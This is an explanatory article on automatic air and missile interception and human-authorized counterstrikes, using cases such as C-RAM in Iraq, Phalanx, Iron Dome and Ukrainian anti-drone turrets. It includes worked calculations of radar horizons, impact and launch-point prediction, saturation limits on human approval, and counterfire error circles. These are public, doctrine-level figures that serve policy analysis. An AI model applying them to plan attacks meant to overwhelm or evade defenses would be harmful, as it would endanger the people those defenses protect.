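# Automatic Interception and Human-Authorized Counterstrikes

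## Two decisions after a launch: stopping the weapon and striking its source

Automatic air defense uses weapons that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets, shells and drones without waiting for a human order. Many militaries keep such weapons on ships and around bases. Interception means destroying or disabling a munition or drone on its way to its target. A counterstrike is an attack on the launcher, its crew or the territory the munition came from. One principle holds that interception may be automated, but a person should decide on any counterstrike.

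An attack on al-Asad Airbase in western Iraq shows how much time can separate the two decisions. At about 6:30 p.m. Baghdad time on January 20, 2024, militants backed by Iran fired several ballistic missiles and rockets at the base. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, reported the same day that the base's air defenses intercepted most of the missiles and the others hit the base (*Iranian-backed militants attack al-Asad Airbase, Iraq*, 2024). According to the conflict-research organization Crisis Group (2024), the Pentagon later confirmed that four Americans had been wounded and had all returned to duty, and a White House official promised a response "to establish deterrence."

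That response came a little over three days after the attack, when US aircraft struck three facilities used by the militia Kataib Hezbollah and other groups. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Strike Kataib Hezbollah Capabilities in Iraq* (2024) described the targets as headquarters, storage and training sites for rockets, missiles and attack drones. The strikes were carried out "at President Biden's direction," according to an official statement quoted in *US stages retaliatory airstrikes against Iran-backed militias in Iraq, officials say* (Martinez and Flaherty, ABC News, 2024).

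CENTCOM did not disclose whether crews at al-Asad approved each interception or let the defenses operate automatically. Either way, the crews had only the missiles' flight time to act. A storage site is still worth bombing three days later, and in that time officials could determine who was responsible, choose among targets and consider what the militia and Iran might do next. The pressure to speed up counterstrikes is strongest for mobile launchers, because they drive off a few minutes after firing.

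The principle allows a machine to intercept on its own under human supervision, but requires a person's authorization before anyone fires at the source. This is a design choice rather than a technical necessity, as the Harpy shows. This decades-old Israeli drone can circle over an area for up to nine hours, wait for signals that match its stored library of enemy radars, and dive on the transmitter with no human involved. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the Harpy as an example of how much autonomy ordinary software can deliver.

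No single law sets out the principle either. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, expressed a similar personal view, that a decision to use lethal force against another human needs to involve a human. A news report described this as official policy, and Allen replied that it was not. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, likewise called the "human in the loop" requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Commanders, engineers and political leaders maintain the principle, and they could change it.

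### Approving a shot and stopping a shot

Selecting a target means choosing a particular object to attack, and engaging it means firing. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can do both without further action by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon system, an operator selects the target or a specific group of targets, though the machine may then track them, time the shot and guide the missile. As Allen stressed in the CSIS commentary, autonomy in other functions does not count, so a missile is not autonomous merely because it plans its own route. A gun that picks out a falling mortar round and fires at it on its own is autonomous under this definition, while a radar that computes the mortar's firing position and passes it to an officer is not, no matter how little human effort the computation took.

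A person can supervise such a gun by approving each shot before it is fired, often called having a human "in the loop," or by vetoing shots it would otherwise fire, called having a human "on the loop." US policy calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

Requiring an operator's approval and allowing a veto differ most when the operator is slow, distracted or cut off. Without a response, a gun that needs approval doesn't fire and the rocket gets through, while a gun that fires unless vetoed still fires. A veto is also useful only if there is time to use it, and an operator with two seconds to judge a radar track has little real ability to object.

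The Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. Horowitz explained that a sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats are coming in than a human can track and engage. In that mode, human judgment enters earlier, when a commander authorizes the gun's use to defend the ship and when the operator turns the switch. Horowitz would drop the talk of loops altogether, because it suggests that a human constantly watches over each shot, which isn't true even of ordinary guided weapons. The complaint is fair, but the distinction between approval and veto still holds, because at any given moment the gun either requires human permission to fire or doesn't.

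### Escalation, provocation and catalytic war

Escalation is a step that widens a conflict or makes it more violent. Interception usually escalates a conflict little, since it destroys a weapon the attacker has already expended. A counterstrike can kill people and hit someone's territory, and it gives the other side a reason to fire again.

A counterstrike can also hit the wrong people. In a provoked engagement, an adversary or third party deliberately triggers a defender's fire with a real or fake attack. They might launch a rocket from a village whose inhabitants they want shelled, or plant a false track in a radar network. A defender who only intercepts loses some ammunition, but if the counterstrike were automatic, whoever provoked it would in effect choose its target.

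Cold War strategists worried about the same trick on the largest scale. In a catalytic war, a third party sets two powers fighting each other, for instance with an attack that each blames on the other. Academics were writing about the idea by 1962, when the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war*. Many considered the nuclear version unworkable, but Johnson (2021) argued in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made it more plausible, because a non-state group could set off a chain of reaction and counter-retaliation without acquiring its own nuclear weapon.

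In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson uses a 2016 hoax as an illustration. A site named AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defense ministry then exposed the report as fiction.

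The hoax is weak evidence that catalytic war is likely, because it produced a threatening post and no attack. It is more useful as evidence that a human decision-maker can be fooled, as the minister was. But a post on Twitter left time for a denial, which an automatic salvo would not have done. Horowitz treats nuclear weapons as the exception to the looser American practice. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision to use them.

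A machine can take over many steps of a decision without making it fully automatic. A review of Johnson's book from the Arms Control Association quotes the point that delegation to machines is a continuum, with a separate choice at each stage of an attack. In a counterstrike against a rocket team, software may detect the launch, compute the firing position and propose a weapon, but leave the order to a person. How much that person can add to the decision depends on what the software shows and how much time there is to review it.

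### Active defense and attack operations in US doctrine

American doctrine separated shooting down a missile from attacking its launcher well before the Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for Joint Theater Missile Defense* (1996) listed passive defense, active defense and "attack operations" as distinct measures. Passive defense includes warning, shelter and camouflage. Active defense destroys the missile or spoils its effect. Attack operations target the launcher and everything that supplies or directs it.

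The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) divides the air campaign into "defensive counterair" and "offensive counterair." Defensive counterair deals with whatever tries to penetrate friendly airspace, and active defense is part of it. Attack operations belong to offensive counterair, and their targets include fixed and mobile launchers, command posts, fuel stores, repair crews, and the bridges and tunnels that mobile missiles depend on.

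Authority to fire reaches the two by different routes. For missile defense the Joint Chiefs want it at the lowest practical level, because the timelines are so short. The air defense commander keeps control by setting conditions beforehand, including a "weapons control status" for a given area and time:

- Weapons free: units may engage anything they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight, the normal status: units may fire only on targets identified as hostile.
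- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defense or on orders from above.

Attack operations normally begin with staffs nominating and ranking targets for the commander. There is a faster process for mobile launchers, which may be exposed for only minutes, and the Joint Chiefs advise planning for those cases and delegating authority in advance. Under the doctrine, some enemy weapons of mass destruction, and the means of delivering them, may also go on a restricted or no-strike list because striking them could cause escalation.

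The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate interception from counterstrikes and separate the approvals for each, but they leave open how much of either task a computer performs. They therefore set no general rule that machines may intercept but may not strike back. Defending the US homeland against long-range missiles requires positive direction from an authority that the President has delegated, so this kind of interception is, contrary to what one might expect, among the least automatic tasks of all. The Joint Chiefs also prefer destroying missiles before launch to shooting them down afterward, and they recommend that a single commander oversee both tasks using shared sensors. A force that follows this doctrine closely will have the data for a fast counterstrike, and any reason to hold fire will have to come from outside the doctrine.

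### C-RAM in Iraq

In Iraq in the mid-2000s, forces under mortar attack often could not strike back because the fire came from a residential neighborhood. *Counterfire*, meaning artillery or mortar fire back at the guns that have just fired, had been quick and deadly, and the surviving insurgent teams had adapted to it. They would set up a mortar among houses, fire a few rounds at a base and leave before anyone could respond. A blogger signing as Murdoc explained on Military.com in *R2 D2 vs Mortar Rounds* (2005) that a barrage into a residential district was not an option. Citizendium's *Counter-rocket, artillery and mortar* likewise describes destroying rounds in flight as a complement to older methods that destroy the firing site, which may be impractical in a populated area. Murdoc also pointed out that hitting the mortar team does nothing about the rounds already in the air.

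The Army's chief of staff asked for a program in May 2004, and the command in Iraq filed an urgent request that June. The result was C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), which connected existing radars and command networks to the Navy's Phalanx gun. The gun was loaded with shells that destroy themselves in the air, so that rounds that missed would not land intact on the surrounding town. According to the Pentagon test office's fiscal 2006 report, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, sensors and alarms reached Iraq in February 2005 and a gun reached one base in May.

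The test office listed the system's functions as sense, warn, intercept, respond, shape, and command and control. Rider (2008) reported for the Army in *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* that the program office had added "protect" by then. Radars detect an incoming round with help from acoustic and infrared sensors, and software predicts where it will land so people there can take cover. The gun tries to destroy the round, but the system has automatically broken off some engagements that would have endangered friendly aircraft.

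The machine estimates the munition's point of origin from its tracked flight, and its role in the response ends when it reports that location. The test office says the location lets the base commander "determine the best lethal or non-lethal response." In 2005, the response could be to send a Hunter drone there, either to attack with laser-guided weapons or to follow the mortar team until ground troops caught up. A program briefing from NDIA (2010), the defense industry's association, shows the interception system and the counterfire systems as separate parts of one network.

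Human-authorized counterstrikes produced results before automatic interception did. C-RAM supported an attack on two mortar teams in September 2005 that killed 11 insurgents, according to an earlier briefing from NDIA (2009), and the gun did not make its first interception until March 2006. By late March 2008, the gun had stopped 100 rockets and mortar rounds, and the system had issued more than 1,500 localized warnings. Rider did not report how many rounds got past the gun, so a success rate can't be calculated. In March 2010, 15 bases had the sensors and alarms, but only 3 of them could intercept. The other 12 relied on warnings, shelters and a commander's decision about how to respond.

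C-RAM was defending the US embassy in Baghdad on March 7, 2026, a week into the war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran, when attackers launched four rockets toward the compound. A security official told AFP that air defenses intercepted three and the fourth fell in an open area (*Rocket attack intercepted over US embassy in Baghdad*, 2026). Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post (2026), reported that C-RAM intercepted one rocket and that none landed inside the embassy, although Iraqi security officials had earlier described a hit on its helicopter pad. The order to pursue those responsible came from another government, when Iraq's caretaker prime minister, Mohammed Shia al-Sudani, told his country's military and security agencies to go after them, according to AP's *Baghdad US Embassy Strike Foiled by Air Defenses* (2026).

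## How a machine intercepts an incoming munition

C-RAM, a Patriot missile battery and the launcher on a tank's turret all go through roughly the same steps to stop a munition. Sensors detect an object, and software builds a track of its movement, works out what kind of object it is and predicts where it will hit. The system then compares the result with rules that people entered earlier, fires, and checks whether the shot worked. The US Army's *FM 3-01*, a 2020 manual on air and missile defense, describes the same work as establishing an air picture, classifying and identifying every track, evaluating the threat to the defended sites, and controlling the units that fire. The systems differ mostly in how much time they have and in whether a person must act before the weapon fires.

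### From radar echo to predicted impact point

Suppose someone fires one unguided rocket at a town where the defending crew has already chosen the radar's position and the part of the sky it searches. The radar sends out pulses and receives echoes from the rocket, but also from birds, rain and hillsides, so the software discards echoes below a set strength. A low threshold detects small rockets sooner but produces more false alarms. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* (2026) reports that Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret, must also first tell a bird from a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers.

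A single radar echo gives only a position. Software forms a track when several echoes in a row fit the motion of one object, and it computes speed and direction from their spacing. In THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, the radar detects an object, verifies that it is of interest and only then starts a track, according to the US Army's *FM 44-100-2*, an older manual. Waiting for more echoes makes a false track less likely but takes extra seconds. Operators can correct a track at this stage if they have time to look at the screen.

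Speed, course and height then narrow down what the object is. An airliner cruises level at about 250 m/s and 10 km up, a rocket follows an arc, and some anti-ship missiles fly a few meters above the waves. THAAD's radar sorts objects into ballistic missiles, "air-breathing" threats (aircraft and cruise missiles, whose engines take in air) and everything else, then matches ballistic missiles to known types. Crews judge separately whose object it is, using transponder signals, flight corridors and other information. Patriot and Aegis crews have shot down aircraft they had misidentified.

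Once the rocket's motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of its path. Leaving out air resistance, a rocket at height *h*, climbing at speed *w* and moving horizontally at speed *u*, will land after *t* seconds, where

t = (w + √(w² + 2gh)) / g

and *g* is 9.8 m/s². It will land at a distance of *u* × *t*. If the radar finds the rocket 2,000 m up, climbing at 200 m/s and moving horizontally at 250 m/s, the rocket has about 49 seconds left and will land 12.3 km farther on. Air resistance shortens that distance, so a usable prediction has to include it, and new echoes allow the software to correct the estimate. Small errors matter. Getting the horizontal speed wrong by 1% moves the predicted impact by more than 120 m, which can be the difference between a field and a street.

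The defense system has to predict where a rocket will land from its actual flight, because knowing the attacker's target isn't much help. The Iranian Fajr 3, for example, can land up to a kilometer from a target 40 km away, according to the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science-education organization.

Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, saves interceptors by calculating whether a rocket will fall in a built-up area and leaving alone those that will land in open ground. *Lessons from the Iron Dome* (Shapir, 2013) lists this among the system's important advantages. People decide beforehand which areas to protect, and a farmer working outside them has to rely on the siren.

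A cruise missile or a drone can turn, so it has no fixed impact point. Software can only extend its present course and estimate how close it will pass to something worth defending. With an unguided rocket, software can also project the track backward to estimate the launch point.

### Checking the rules, firing and judging the result

The software then compares the object's track, type and predicted impact point with preset conditions. A simple rule for a base might allow fire at any descending object that is moving faster than 200 m/s and is due to land inside the fence, provided it sends no friendly transponder signal and no friendly aircraft is near the line of fire. Such a rule depends on decisions made by higher command. In the US system, the joint force commander approves a ranked list of places to defend, and the weapons control status limits what units may shoot at.

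On US warships, crews can enter rules of this kind, called "doctrine," into the combat system. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for ships' manuals, describes a function for entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to particular threats and surroundings.

Besides deciding which missiles to engage, Israel has to choose among several interceptor systems. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* reported in 2026 that automation largely handles this choice, under a policy set by the air force. An official it quoted complained about attempts to extend David's Sling, a medium-range system, to cover Iranian missiles that Israel needs to hit outside the atmosphere. If the official was right, the weakness lay in a policy adopted well before the attack, and an operator watching one engagement could have done little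 about it.

A gun has to aim ahead of a moving target. If bullets take one second to arrive and a drone is crossing at 100 m/s, the gun must point 100 m in front of it. Sky Sentinel receives radar data, finds the drone with its own optics, computes the drone's speed and path, allows for wind resistance and calculates how far ahead to aim. Its developers told UNITED24 Media that a millimeter of looseness in a moving part could put shots tens of meters off at a distance. An operator can cancel the shot before the first round leaves the barrel and can cut a burst short after that, but can't stop bullets already in the air.

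Sensors then check whether the target has broken up, changed course or kept coming. Phalanx does this by itself. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists automatic detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment" among Phalanx's functions. The system can fire again at a target that is still coming if time and ammunition remain.

A successful interception can still hurt people. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian air force reserve officer, explained in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that every interception drops wreckage, and that a falling warhead can explode at window height. Ukraine places its turrets near power plants and other critical sites, where drones fly low on their final approach, so some of the wreckage falls on cities.

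### What the operator does in each system

In Phalanx's manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer selects the threat, fires and assesses the result unless the operator steps in. Some Navy ships have a wider network, the Ship Self-Defense System, that covers several weapons at once. According to a Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, this system either recommends engaging a threat or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and launches decoys itself.

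The land-based Phalanx used in C-RAM is still one of the US Army's short-range defenses, according to the Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022). A warship can keep friendly aircraft well away from its gun, but this is harder at a base on land, where helicopters and drones come and go all day. Software that breaks off an engagement near a friendly aircraft therefore handles some of the monitoring that a supervisor would otherwise have to do.

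Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's main radar to its missiles. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) reports that the radar can track more than 100 targets while it also searches and guides missiles. Doctrine gives a crew finer control over so many tracks than a single on-off switch for automatic fire would. Its rules could allow automatic reactions to a fast, sea-skimming missile but require approval for anything that might be an airliner. An officer therefore has to know which rules are active and what they will do when an unexpected object meets their conditions.

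Patriot has separate settings for automating identification and engagement. An early US Army field manual describes automatic and manual modes for identification, and automatic and semiautomatic modes for engagement. If a crew approves every shot but leaves identification to the computer, it is approving attacks on objects the computer has already labeled hostile. This approval protects against a wrong label only if the operator has an independent way to check it, such as a flight plan or a call to another unit, and enough time to do so.

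In one account, from Israel Today, a soldier makes the final decision by pressing Iron Dome's firing switch. The report quoted an operator named Elisha, who said that crews have to pick "in a flash" which rockets to shoot down when many arrive together. This fits Shapir's description of automatic filtering. The computer can drop the rockets headed for open ground, and the soldier then approves a short list of the others.

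Trophy protects tanks and other armored vehicles from weapons that arrive too quickly for a person to approve each interception. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 200 m/s covers 100 m in half a second. Radar on the vehicle tracks the incoming weapon, and Trophy fires a burst of metal projectiles to destroy it or set it off early. According to the manufacturer's page, Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection System*, the system engages only threats that endanger the vehicle, and users can define protection zones around it. Trophy also reports the shooter's location to the crew, who choose whether to fire back.

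Trophy's crew, then, supervises the system mostly by deciding when and in which directions it may fire. The obvious worry is the safety of soldiers walking beside the vehicle. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, passed on a suggestion from senior sergeants who tried Iron Fist, a comparable system on the Bradley fighting vehicle, that the commander be able to put chosen zones on standby while infantry climb in and out. DOT&E had earlier warned in *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program* that the vehicle or its crew may still be harmed after a successful interception. On the Abrams tank, it expects the ordinary armor to absorb what is left of the weapon.

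### Gun turrets and interceptor drones in 2025 and 2026

Russia launched more than 2,100 missiles and 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, which belongs to a Ukrainian government fundraising platform. That is about 230 drones a day. Shooting a missile at each drone is ruinously expensive. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026) puts the cost of an Iranian Shahed at around $35,000 and that of some American interceptors at around $4 million.

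Sky Sentinel, a heavy machine gun on a rotating mount, costs about $150,000. It was in early combat testing in May 2025, and by October 2026 more than 12 were defending Kyiv. Its developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* (2026) reported that Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, had doubted such turrets could hit jet-powered drones but said they had shot down several, including the Geran-5. Ihnat also stressed their limited range. The US Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), which recommends similar weapons for American forces, lists bad weather as another weakness.

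UNITED24 Media's descriptions of the turret are clearer about whether it aims without a soldier than about whether it fires without one. The outlet wrote that the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret aims. Its earlier article, *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Drones* (2025), claimed that any drone or missile approaching a Ukrainian city "automatically becomes a target," and explained that no soldier has to aim the gun. This simple targeting rule depends on local conditions. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022, so a turret in Kyiv doesn't have to distinguish a Shahed from an airliner, but it still has to avoid Ukraine's own aircraft and drones.

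In July 2026 Allen Control Systems announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen its Bullfrog turret, which the Army and Navy already use. Bullfrog detects and tracks drones and aims a standard machine gun at them. The company claims a range of nearly half a mile and a cost of as little as $10 per kill. A machine gun can also hit targets other than drones, as TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) pointed out, so software settings and orders have to restrict it to incoming drones.

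An interceptor drone chases the attacking drone and rams it or explodes beside it. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces how Ukraine developed these interceptors as Russia stepped up its attacks. Typically a radar operator directs a pilot toward the target and the pilot steers by video, though some models home in by themselves over the last stretch. When a pilot steers, he or she selects the target and can break off until shortly before impact, so these new weapons are less automatic than a Phalanx from 1980. Piloted interceptors also depend on trained pilots and working data links. *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, October 2026) describes interruptions to the satellite internet service as a threat to Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones.

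### How much time a ship has

A low-flying missile stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is fairly close. Radar waves bend slightly along the surface, and with the usual allowance for that, the greatest distance at which a radar can detect an object is about

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where *d* is in kilometers and the two heights, of the radar and of the object, are in meters. For a radar 20 m up and a missile flying at 5 m, the formula gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in roughly 90 seconds. At 900 m/s it needs about 30.

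The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose that the ship takes 10 seconds to detect the missile and form a reliable track, that its interceptors average 600 m/s, and that it must hit the missile at least 2 km away. Ideally, the first attempt would be at 8 km, so that the ship can try again after a miss. These round figures are illustrative and don't describe a particular ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
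|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| Time left to decide, with one attempt at 2 km | 72 s | 15 s |
| Time left to decide, with a first attempt at 8 km | 42 s | None (about 2 s too late) |

An officer facing the slower missile has time to ask a question and get an answer. The faster one leaves 15 seconds for a single attempt, and allowing time for a second would mean firing before the track is ready. Close-range guns have even less time. A drone flying straight at a Bullfrog crosses the last half mile in about 14 seconds at 200 km/h and under 4 seconds at 800 km/h.

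Some of this time pressure comes from the radar's position. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 m up could detect the same sea-skimming missile from about 235 km, which gives 13 minutes' warning at 300 m/s. To shoot much earlier, the ship would need a data link to the aircraft and an interceptor that could use the aircraft's track. A navy that wants people to approve each shot can use better sensors to give them more time.

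### When many weapons arrive at once

Saturation means sending more weapons at once than a defense can handle. Requiring a human to approve each shot can fail under saturation, even when there would be plenty of time to approve a shot at any one of the weapons alone.

An operator who needs 5 seconds to look at a track and approve a shot can deal with 14 missiles in the 72 seconds available for one attempt against a 300 m/s missile. If 20 such missiles cross the horizon together, the approvals take 100 seconds, so the operator doesn't reach six of them in time. At 900 m/s, the same operator can approve only 3 shots. These are best-case figures, because they assume that the operator never hesitates and looks at the last missile as carefully as the first.

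More operators help if they can divide up the targets without two of them approving shots at the same missile. An operator can also approve a whole group at once, such as every track in one sector that meets certain conditions. That can still count as semi-autonomous under US policy, but the larger and vaguer the group, the more the approval resembles the rules that people enter before an automatic engagement. The remaining option is to switch to automatic fire when the queue grows too long, but the crew then gives up approving individual shots during the most confusing minutes of the attack, when the most objects are in the air.

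An automatic system still can't intercept anything once its launchers are empty. Shapir described an Iron Dome battery as having three launchers with 20 interceptors each. If the crew fires two at every rocket, all 60 are gone after 30 rockets. The supply lasts longer if the battery ignores rockets headed for open ground, and cheap machine-gun ammunition stretches it further, but an attacker can also add decoys to draw fire. An automatic system with loose firing rules could use up its interceptors on decoys faster than a human crew would.

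### Counting interceptions

Ukraine frequently publishes interception figures, but they are easy to misread because what they count varies. On September 30, 2026, the air force reported that it had shot down or jammed 84% of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds (*Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, NV, 2026). *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reported that a third of them evaded interception in October. In late November, the General Staff reported that 77% of jet-powered drones were "shot down" and 91% of other drones were "neutralized" over a week. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) put the number of jets not shot down at 255, which implies that Russia launched about 1,100 that week.

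The September figure includes jammed drones, while the November figure for jets counts those shot down, so the drop from 84% to 77% may partly reflect the difference in counting. That difference less easily explains the gap between about 255 jets not shot down and roughly 70 other drones not neutralized. A plausible reason for this gap is that faster targets leave less time to engage them.

These percentages combine missiles, guns, aircraft, jamming and interceptor drones, so none of them measures automatic fire. For turrets alone, Ukraine's Defense Ministry reported dozens of drones shot down over Kyiv in a month. The ministry also credited turrets in a private air defense project with more than 60 targets, but Vivdych (2026) noticed in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv* that it had given the same number two weeks earlier for all private teams. Even with an accurate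 count of kills, calculating a success rate would require knowing how many drones came within the turrets' range.

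## How a launch site is located and when return fire can be automatic

Software can use the same track that predicts where a shell will land to calculate where it was fired from. The main American radar built for this is the truck-mounted AN/TPQ-53, or Q-53, which can watch either a quarter of the horizon or all of it. According to the US Department of Defense's *AN/TPQ-53 December 2019 SAR* (2019), an acquisition report, the radar locates a munition's point of origin automatically and sends the coordinate to friendly artillery for counterfire. A person then has to judge whether the coordinate is good enough to shoot at and whether to shoot.

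### Extending the arc back to the gun

A counterfire radar needs a clear view of the shell but not of the gun, so it can find a weapon behind a hill. The US Army's *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015), a manual for radar units, describes how two older models, the Q-36 and Q-37, do this. The radar sends out a row of beams, called a search fence, just above the terrain. When an object crosses the fence, software measures its speed, direction and distance, predicts where it will be a moment later and sends more beams there to check whether its path is ballistic, meaning shaped only by gravity and air resistance. If it is, the radar tracks the object for three to eight seconds, depending on the model, and the computer calculates where it was launched and where it will land. The Q-53 builds its tracks from repeated sweeps and skips the separate check, but it extends them back to the ground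 in the same way.

Leaving out air resistance, a shell at height *h* that is climbing at speed *w* left the ground τ seconds earlier, where

τ = (√(w² + 2gh) − w) / g

Suppose the radar finds a howitzer shell 2,000 m up, climbing at 200 m/s and moving horizontally at 250 m/s. Without air resistance, the shell would have left the ground 8.3 seconds earlier, about 2.1 km back. Air resistance has slowed it since launch, so the gun is somewhat farther away, and usable software has to allow for that. Rockets are harder to trace than shells because a motor pushes them during the first part of the flight, so their later, coasting path can't simply be extended back to the launcher.

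Detecting several rounds from one weapon can improve the estimate of its location. The Army's radar software normally averages detections that fall within 200 m of each other into one location. If the errors are independent, averaging four rounds cuts the typical error in half. Averaging does not reduce an error that all four rounds share, such as an incorrect ground elevation, and it can merge two weapons that are close together into one location.

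### Where the errors come from

A radar measures direction as an angle, so the same angular error produces a larger position error at longer range. An error of a tenth of a degree is about 17 m at 10 km and 52 m at 30 km. Distant shells also return weaker echoes and rise above the horizon later, so the software has to estimate more of the arc. The accuracy limits that the US Army lists for the Q-36 and Q-37 therefore increase with range. Half of all estimates for a cannon should fall within 35 m of its true position at 10 km, but only within 105 m at 30 km. For a long-range rocket at 50 km, the limit is 200 m.

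A gun fired at a low angle is harder to locate for two reasons. Its shell stays close to the ground, so the radar can track less of its arc. The path also meets the ground at a shallow slope, which magnifies any error in the terrain height. The software traces the path backward until it reaches ground level, so an incorrect ground level puts the estimated launch point in the wrong place. In an Army example, the radar is set for ground at 1,000 feet but the weapon stands at 1,500, so the software follows the path 500 feet (about 150 m) too far down. This puts the estimate about 150 m behind the gun if the shell left at 45 degrees, and about 570 m behind if it left at 15 degrees. Digital terrain maps let the radar correct for this automatically if they are accurate and the crew has loaded them.

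The backward calculation assumes that only gravity and air act on the shell, which is not true of guided munitions. It still works if a shell steers only near its target, because the radar has already tracked it along an ordinary arc. But a missile that maneuvers while it climbs may leave no simple arc to trace back to the launch site.

Drones and cruise missiles may give no usable point of origin. They fly under power and can turn many times, so extending their present course backward gives a line with no identifiable starting point. Counterfire software rejects objects that aren't on a ballistic path, so it doesn't calculate a launch site for them. The smaller Q-50 radar can track an aircraft well but displays it as something other than a projectile. The attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine present the same problem. To find out where one started, analysts need other evidence, such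 as satellite images, intercepted communications or wreckage, and collecting it can take hours or days, so an automatic counterstrike would have no launch site to target.

### What a 50-meter error means on the ground

Militaries usually state a radar's accuracy as a median error, which can make the radar sound more accurate than it is. DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar* (2015) defines the radar's error for the point of origin this way. The Army's limit for the Q-53 against nearby mortars is a median error of 50 m when the radar scans 360 degrees. At that limit, half of the estimates are more than 50 m off.

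To find a circle that contains most of the errors, one has to assume something about how they scatter. If they follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, then the circle that contains a share *p* of them has the radius

R = m × √(ln(1 / (1 − p)) / ln 2)

where *m* is the median error. For 90% of cases, the square root is 1.82. With a median of 50 m, the radius is therefore about 91 m, and the circle covers 2.6 hectares, or nearly five American football fields. In open country that might hold one mortar and some grass. In a town it could hold dozens of homes, and one estimate in ten would still put the mortar outside the circle.

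The table below applies the same formula to the Army's accuracy limits for the Q-53 against artillery. These limits are the largest errors the Army would accept, so a radar that works well should have smaller errors.

| Distance to the gun | What the radar is watching | Median error | Radius of 90% circle | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | One quarter of the horizon | 30 m | 55 m | 0.9 ha |
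| 20 km | One quarter of the horizon | 60 m | 109 m | 3.8 ha |
| 30 km | One quarter of the horizon | 90 m | 164 m | 8.5 ha |
| 10 km | Full circle | 100 m | 182 m | 10 ha |
| 20 km | Full circle | 200 m | 365 m | 42 ha |

A base with enemies on every side therefore gives up a good deal of accuracy to cover every direction. The bell curve may also understate the larger errors. For cannon at short range, the older radars' limits are 35 m for half of the estimates and 90 m for nine-tenths of them. With a 35 m median, the formula would put the nine-tenths limit at only 64 m. If the Q-53's errors had the same spread as the older radars' relative to their median, the circle containing nine-tenths of its estimates would have a radius of about 129 m for a 50 m median and cover 5.2 hectares, twice the earlier figure.

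All of this assumes that the launcher stays where it was. After three minutes, a truck that drives off at 30 km/h can be anywhere within 1.5 km of its firing point, an area of 7 square kilometers, or about 270 times that of the 2.6-hectare circle. Roads and hills limit where it can go, and most crews need a little time to pack up. Even so, if an officer takes 30 seconds to approve a shot, a moving truck travels another 250 m, five times the radar's median error in this example.

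Numbers like these are why artillery units want to reduce the time humans add to counterfire. But automation can't remove the return shell's flight time, which is most of a minute at ordinary artillery ranges. If the launcher has already left, a shell fired sooner still lands on whoever remained, and counterfire has hit civilians.

### Detections with no weapon behind them

The radar sometimes reports a weapon where there is none. In June 2015 soldiers operated two Q-53s for a total of 500 hours at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, while gun crews fired 1,542 shells, mortar rounds and rockets. DOT&E found that the radar located the firing weapons within the required error under most conditions, though it did worse when several guns fired together. It also often labeled single artillery shells and rockets as mortar rounds. Commanders use the label to choose how much to fire back and with what,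 so a wrong label can waste a mission.

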